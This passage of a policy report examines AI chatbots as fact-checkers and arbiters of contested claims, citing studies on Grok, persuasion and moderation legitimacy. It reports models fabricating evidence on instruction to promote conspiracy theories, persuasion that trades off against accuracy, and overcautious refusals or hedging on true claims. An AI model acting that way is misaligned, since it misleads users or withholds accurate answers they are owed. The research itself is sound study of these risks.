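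Uscinski's warning about agreement applies even more strongly here, because Grok and Perplexity were trained on much of the same writing and search much of the same web. Evidence would make their answers easier for users to check, but Wack and Warren found that Grok named a source or gave a link in only 30% of its answers. In another 60%, it referred vaguely to reports or searches, and in the rest it offered no evidence.

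Like human fact-checkers, Grok and Perplexity were both more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate, even though Musk's company makes Grok. People who asked Grok leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones have in other studies. But when the researchers revealed which model had written the answer, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok, though not to Perplexity, so a correct answer may lose some of its effect because of who owns the model.

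AI models do much worse on breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the start of the June 2025 war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers. Grok sometimes confirmed and sometimes denied the damage shown in an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. A month earlier, during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, it had mistaken old footage of an airport in Sudan for a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. eNCA's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* describes how people asked chatbots to check rumours about that conflict and received more falsehoods.

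ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the war that began in Iran on 28 February 2026, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material but at other times answered accurately and cited human fact-checkers. Wack and Warren's sample ended on the day the war started, so their more favourable figures don't cover it. Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most* strongly advises against trusting Grok about a single fast-moving story, though it accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong over many requests.

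Newer models will probably misidentify things less often, such as by confusing Sudan with Pakistan. Better reasoning helps less when the evidence doesn't exist yet. In the first hour after an explosion, a model that searches the web will find mostly the rumours it has been asked to check, and the best answer may be that nobody knows. Over time, AI may also weaken some of its own sources. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes a study in which volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes on X in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from earlier trends.

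### A ruling that Facebook withdrew

On 8 February 2021 Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 is man-made to the list of false claims it would remove. Many virologists had publicly rejected the idea that the virus was engineered. The next day, scientists on a World Health Organization mission to Wuhan called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". But the mission had received only limited data from China, and in March the organisation's head said all explanations remained open. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that investigators should take both a natural origin and a laboratory accident seriously. On 26 May President Biden announced he had ordered a further intelligence review, and Facebook said it would stop removing the claim.

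In September 2020, PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to a virologist's claim that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory and was man-made. It withdrew the article on 17 May 2021. In *Checking the Fact Checkers*, Friedman quotes PolitiFact's explanation that its sources had said nobody could have manipulated the virus, but that this assertion was "now more widely disputed".

These reversals don't mean that the claim was true. In August 2021 most US intelligence agencies judged, with low confidence, that the virus was not genetically engineered. Several agencies have favoured a laboratory accident, but that could have involved a natural virus. Facebook's mistake was to treat an unsettled question as settled. Its wording didn't ban the accident theory, but a moderator working quickly, or a classifier searching for posts about laboratories, could easily have confused that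 theory with the claim that the virus was engineered.

Facebook paid PolitiFact and other fact-checkers, and Facebook and PolitiFact had both relied on much the same group of scientists. The agreement between the platform, the fact-checker and the quoted experts was therefore really one judgement, though an observer might have counted it as three.

Facebook made the mistake worse by deleting posts. PolitiFact could put a correction above its article so that readers saw what had changed, but Facebook couldn't do that with posts it had deleted. The deletions also removed from the debate arguments that later changed many people's minds. Facebook could instead have attached a dated label saying that most virologists doubted the claim but that investigators lacked important records, and it would not have had to withdraw that statement in May.

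### Rare falsehoods and wrongful flags

A company that finds fact-checkers too slow may want software to judge every post. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of false posts and 95% of accurate ones, and that 1% of a million posts are false. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 false posts, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 accurate ones. Only about 16% of its 59,000 flags are on false posts.

In general, if b is the share of posts that are false, s the share of false posts that the classifier catches, and c the share of accurate posts that it correctly leaves alone, then:

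share of flags that are correct = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c))

The share of a classifier's flags that are correct depends heavily on how many posts are false. If 1% of posts are false, the classifier would have to leave about 99.9% of accurate posts unflagged for nine in ten of its flags to be correct.

A second check helps a lot if it is independent. Suppose human reviewers, also right 95% of the time, examine all 59,000 flagged posts. They would correctly confirm 9,025 flags on false posts and wrongly confirm 2,475 on accurate ones, so 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. But if the reviewers trust the software or rely on the same mistaken expert, they will repeat many of the software's errors. In early 2021, a reviewer checking posts about the origin of COVID-19 against PolitiFact would have confirmed Facebook's mistake.

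Wrongful flags also affect how fair the system looks. Suppose two political camps each write half of the million posts, but Camp B writes three times as many false ones as Camp A.

| | Camp A | Camp B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| False posts | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
| False posts flagged | 2,375 | 7,125 | 9,500 |
| Accurate posts flagged | 24,875 | 24,625 | 49,500 |
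| Share of flags that are correct | 9% | 22% | 16% |

The classifier treats both camps identically, but Camp B receives 17% more flags in total. Each camp can also cite more than 24,000 wrongly flagged accurate posts as evidence that the platform is biased. A small real bias would be hard to see among so many errors. If the classifier wrongly flagged 6% of Camp B's accurate posts instead of 5%, perhaps because it misclassified the camp's slang, that would add about 4,900 wrongly flagged posts.

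The 95% figure is also generous for contested claims. To measure accuracy, a company needs a set of posts with known answers. In Allen and colleagues' study, the three fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the articles that Facebook's software had selected. For the other half, the classifier's measured accuracy would depend partly on which fact-checker the company asked.

A platform can avoid much of the base-rate problem by judging only posts that somebody has questioned. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts that users asked it about in early 2026, and called 51% of them true. If those verdicts are roughly right, about half of the questioned posts were false, and about 95% of the flags from a judge with 95% accuracy would be correct. The judge would also reassure people about many accurate posts they had doubted. But it would never examine a false post that every reader believed.

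## Whether the objections to a state arbiter carry over to AI

Fact-checkers, crowds and AI models all judge clear claims better than disputed ones. Critics of misinformation laws complained about accuracy, but they also objected to the power to punish, vague rules and unaccountable officials. The main views on arbiters also differ on whether these objections apply to AI.

Whether the objections carry over depends on what the AI does. A chatbot answers people's questions, while a moderation system deletes what people have written. A government can also dictate a model's answers, as China already does on some subjects through its rules.

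| Objection | A chatbot's answer | An AI system that removes posts | A model whose answers a government prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Mostly doesn't apply, since users can ignore the answer | Applies in a weaker form, since the author loses an audience but faces no fine | Applies to the developer, and users may never know |
| Vague standards | Applies weakly, since a vague rule punishes nobody | Applies | Applies strongly, since the developer will follow the safest reading |
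| Unaccountable deciders | Applies to the company | Applies to the company | Applies unless voters can find out what the government ordered |
| No appeal | Applies, but matters less | Applies unless the platform offers one | Applies to users, though a developer may be able to sue |
| Capture by those in power | Applies to owners, and to officials who put pressure on them | Applies in the same way | Applies most strongly |
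| Over-removal | Takes the form of refusals and needless hedging | Applies | Takes the form of refusals and omissions |

Almost all the objections to a state arbiter still apply when software replaces human moderators. If a classifier deletes the Australian parent's post about vaccinating a healthy 13-year-old under the same vague definition a clerk would have used, the parent loses the same audience. An appeal may be less useful, because a score of 0.93 isn't a reason the parent can answer. Unlike a state, a platform can't imprison anyone, but a law that fines platforms for leaving posts up still puts the state's power behind the deletion.

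### The freedom to leave

A chatbot can't fine people or stop them from publishing. Someone who thinks an answer is wrong can ignore it or try another model. This is a strong reply to the objection about coercion. It also weakens the complaint about appeals, since people don't need to appeal against advice they can reject.

But this freedom protects users only if they can tell when an answer is bad. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for it, and fell by 12.1 when the model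 argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects.

In both of these experiments, participants rated the misleading model about as unbiased as the honest one and thought it gave them more new information. In the first, their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. Across all four experiments, people rated the model that argued against conspiracies slightly higher, but that advantage didn't depend on how many falsehoods the conversations contained. Customers therefore can't be expected to abandon a model because it misleads them.

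People who do switch may choose a model for its politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots from GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and reflected left-leaning principles, and the other used right-leaning sites and principles. When participants could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Both chatbots were fairly accurate, correctly labelling at least 80% of true headlines and 85% of false ones. But the researchers had told both to consult professional fact-checkers where possible, and a company selling a partisan chatbot wouldn't have to do that.

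### Why a model cannot abstain

A state can decline to rule on a claim. If parliament passes no law on vaccine misinformation, the parent's post stays up and other people can answer it. A chatbot doesn't have that option, for the following reasons:

1. Someone who asks a model a factual question gets some reply, even if it is only a refusal.
2. Any reply gives that person an idea of how settled the question is. A list of competing views suggests that experts are divided, and a refusal may suggest that the truth is unknown or dangerous.
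3. The reply is often the only account the person sees at that moment.
4. The developer therefore can't avoid influencing what people believe about contested facts, and can only choose how to do it.

Experiments by He and colleagues give some support to the second step. Their chatbots had to begin each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", and participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after. When a chatbot called a false headline unverifiable, trust in it fell by 0.49 points in one experiment and 0.66 in the other. For true headlines, the same verdict lowered trust by 0.63 points in the first experiment and raised it by 0.19 in the second. Not all of these changes were statistically significant. Still, declining to give a verdict can affect readers' trust, though the direction is hard to predict.

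An earlier experiment suggests that too much caution can make a fact-checker useless. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), ChatGPT identified 90% of false headlines but labelled only 15% of true headlines as true, and its verdicts didn't significantly help readers tell true headlines from false ones.

A model arguably comes close to silence when it declines to answer and refers the user elsewhere. In 2024 Google made its Gemini chatbot decline many questions about elections and suggest Google Search instead. For a settled question, though, this passes the decision to whoever ranks the search results, which in this case was also Google. Saying that nobody knows yet is also an answer, and on breaking news it is often the accurate one.

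States also make factual claims when they publish statistics and give health advice. But they can refrain from ruling on other people's statements, and a moderation system can do the same by leaving a post up. The argument therefore justifies a chatbot taking positions on contested facts, but not an AI system deleting posts about them.

A developer still has to decide how sure a model should be before it states something plainly. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, W the loss from stating it if it is false, and c the loss from hedging. A plain statement has an expected loss of (1 − p) × W, so it beats hedging when p is greater than 1 − c/W. If W is 1 and c is 0.1, the model should plainly state any claim that is more than 90% likely to be true. If a law penalises false answers but not evasive ones, raising W to 5, the threshold rises to 98%, and the model will hedge about a claim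 that is 95% likely to be true.

When a chatbot gives a vague answer although a better one was available, that is its version of over-removal. It may be harder to notice than a deleted post, which gives the author a reason to complain, because the user may not know about the better answer.

### How far AI changes minds

These questions matter more because chatbots can influence what people believe. The best-known evidence comes from experiments in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

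In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about this study because the researchers had found errors in their public dataset and inconsistencies in how they had screened participants. In September, Costello and colleagues published corrected data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but hardly changed the main results. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

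The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 ordinary political issues. In an average condition, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

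Supplying a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective tactic, but the methods that made models more persuasive generally also made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to concentrate on information, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The researchers estimated that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

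The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model trying to produce many supporting claims probably runs out of accurate ones. This is mildly reassuring, since a developer wouldn't have to give up much influence to make its model honest. But a developer could also make a model less accurate without meaning to. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Users had no say in that update and no easy way to detect the drop in accuracy.

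AI can also influence what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models talked to British adults about real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Participants were more likely to sign than people who had discussed something unrelated, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The tactics that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A company or government could therefore influence politics by having a model encourage one side's supporters to act, and even a good standard of truth wouldn't prevent this, because the model wouldn't need to say anything false.

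In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to an AI, and in most of them they had told the model to be persuasive. Ordinary answers probably have smaller effects. The study by He and colleagues came closer to everyday use because participants asked whether a headline was true, and mistaken verdicts influenced them too. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in it fell by about one point out of five. When the chatbot called a false headline true, trust in it rose by 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in the other.

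### Private answers from a few companies

Outsiders seldom see a chatbot's mistakes, because it usually answers in private. Wack and Warren cite an analysis of 169,137 exchanges, which found that even Grok's public replies on X often have small audiences. The posts people ask Grok about also overlap little with those that receive Community Notes, so volunteers seldom check the same claims.

A chatbot can repeat the same mistake to many people in separate conversations. He and colleagues found that their chatbots gave highly consistent verdicts when different participants asked about the same headline. If 1,000 local newspapers each have an independent 10% chance of getting a claim wrong, about 100 will get it wrong, and their readers can find the correct version in any of the other 900. If everyone instead relies on one model with the same 10% chance of error, the expected number of misled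 readers is the same, but there is a 10% chance that nearly everyone gets the same wrong answer, with no rival account to contradict it.

The real market lies between these extremes. Only a few companies can afford to build a leading model, as He and colleagues note, and some have very large audiences. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. Voters can't remove a company's owner for abusing control of information, as they can a government. When Grok gave an answer Elon Musk disliked, he got a different one within a day.

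The ability to build persuasive AI is not confined to the largest companies. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, which anyone can download, and used a second model to select its most persuasive replies. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But a campaign group with such a model still has to get people to talk to it, and the 2026 study of petitions suggests that getting people's attention may be the main obstacle to persuasion by AI. The largest companies already have that attention, so their power depends as much on their audiences as on the quality of their models.

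Private conversations do allow one remedy that newspapers lack. After misleading people, Costello and colleagues had a model rebut the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, people's belief in the conspiracy theory then fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before they were misled. A developer that stores conversations could find users who had received a seriously wrong answer and send them a correction. This would require searching their chat histories, which many people would dislike, though they might think it worthwhile to correct a false polling date.

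### Whose rulings people accept

Experiments can test whether people accept a ruling they disagree with, but not whether they have good reason to accept it, as legitimacy requires.

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed decisions to delete or keep divisive posts to 93 American Facebook users. Each participant saw four decisions, one attributed to paid contractors, one to an algorithm, one to an expert panel and one to a jury of users. The researchers had chosen the outcomes at random. Participants answered five questions about each process, such as whether it was fair and whether Facebook should keep using it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score with a range of 20 points.

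Expert panels scored 1.8 points above algorithms and 1.7 above juries, though the researchers had expected juries to do best because they resemble a democratic institution. Half the participants called the algorithm the most impartial process, but about a third called it the least trustworthy, often because they thought software couldn't understand context.

Whether people agreed with the decision mattered far more. The score differed by 7.4 points between those who disagreed most and those who agreed most, about four times the gap between expert panels and algorithms. One of the five questions asked how satisfied people were with how the decision was handled, which probably exaggerates this effect a little, but the results for the separate questions were consistent with the total.

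The expert panel's advantage was about as large among people who disliked the decision as among those who liked it, so a better procedure gained some acceptance even from people who didn't get their way. Participants saw only a short description of each process, with no detailed reasons, no chance to appeal, and no past record to judge. Courts earn acceptance over many years, which a 15-minute experiment can't reproduce. With so few participants, the exact sizes of the effects are also uncertain.

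People may find it easier to agree on a general rule. For *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (2023), Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues asked 2,564 Americans in late 2021 to decide what should happen in hypothetical cases. Participants chose to remove the posts in 58% of cases about climate change denial, 66% about vaccines, 69% about election denial and 71% about Holocaust denial. Severe consequences raised support for removal by nine percentage points and support for suspending the account by 19. The poster's political party made little difference, and neither did whether the information was completely false or only misleading, although that distinction is important to lawyers.

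This is evidence of broad support for acting on harmful falsehoods, but Republicans split almost evenly on three of the four topics and mostly preferred to leave climate change denial alone. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* helps to explain the partisan difference. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans headlines and told them that fact-checkers had found each one false. Democrats wanted the headline removed 69% of the time and Republicans 34%. Democrats called removal censorship 29% of the time and Republicans 65%. The gap was much the same among people who agreed that the headline was inaccurate.

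Even a perfectly accurate arbiter would therefore face a partisan dispute if it deleted posts. Self-interest explains only part of the gap. Democrats were more willing to remove false headlines that favoured Republicans (75%) than those that favoured their own side (64%), while Republicans were equally reluctant to remove either kind. Both surveys date from 2021, after the attack on the Capitol and the suspension of Donald Trump's social media accounts, and opinions may have changed since.

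A chatbot avoids this dispute because its answer doesn't delete anything. In He and colleagues' experiments, people mostly accepted correct verdicts, even from a chatbot they saw as politically distant. Trust in true headlines rose by about one point out of five, and trust in false ones fell by about 0.8. Political distance weakened the effect only for true headlines that were unwelcome to the participant. In another experiment, described on the LSE USAPP blog (2025), people saw fictional social media posts with randomly assigned fact-checks. The results suggest that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with false posts.

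In *@Grok Is This True?*, by contrast, readers split by party over Grok's fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them. The chatbots in the experiments by He and colleagues had no famous owner, so people may judge a chatbot more by whose side they think its owner is on than by the slant of a particular answer. It is not always good that people readily accept a chatbot's verdicts, since participants in those experiments believed wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

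### When a government prescribes the answer

When a state prescribes a chatbot's answer, it enforces that answer with penalties, and users receive it in private. Under Singapore's law, readers can usually see both the original post and the correction, and the publisher knows which minister gave the order. A chatbot user would see only the official version, perhaps with no sign that an official had chosen it. The developer might be able to challenge the requirement in court, but the user would have no order to appeal.

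Vague wording would also do more damage when a law applies to AI. Someone who writes one post can ask a court what the law means, but a developer has to turn it into a rule for millions of answers before any court has interpreted it. The safest rule is to avoid the subject.

A government that wanted models to mislead would face few technical obstacles. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told four leading models of early 2026 to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied in 88% to 97% of conversations and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21%. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build models that resist such instructions, but a government that can prescribe answers could forbid developers from doing so.

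The case for a general duty of accuracy is stronger. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk them hardly changed. The instruction relied on what the model had already learned about the evidence, not on an official list of truths.

But most of the theories were plainly false, and the researchers' fact-checks classified 91% of them as false. The same instruction would help much less with an unsettled question, such as the origin of COVID-19 in early 2021. The remaining 4.6 points also show a limit of any accuracy rule, because the model could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. A regulator that tried to ban this too would have to decide which context each answer needed.

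Voting information is a stronger case for a government requirement. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies disinformation and extremism, reports that 12% of chatbots' answers to questions about the US elections could have seriously misled voters. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, a day late. Another 16% were accurate but left out something important, such as a deadline. 89% of GPT-5.5's answers were accurate, specific and complete, compared with 61% of Muse Spark's.

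A law could require chatbots to give the official polling date or link to the election authority's page. This would slightly extend Khan's exception for narrow election rules. Most of the objections to a state arbiter would have little force against it, because the standard is precise and anyone can check it. Officials also don't need to claim better judgement than their critics, because the law sets the date. This reasoning wouldn't extend to claims about whether officials counted the votes honestly, since they would then be ruling on their own conduct.
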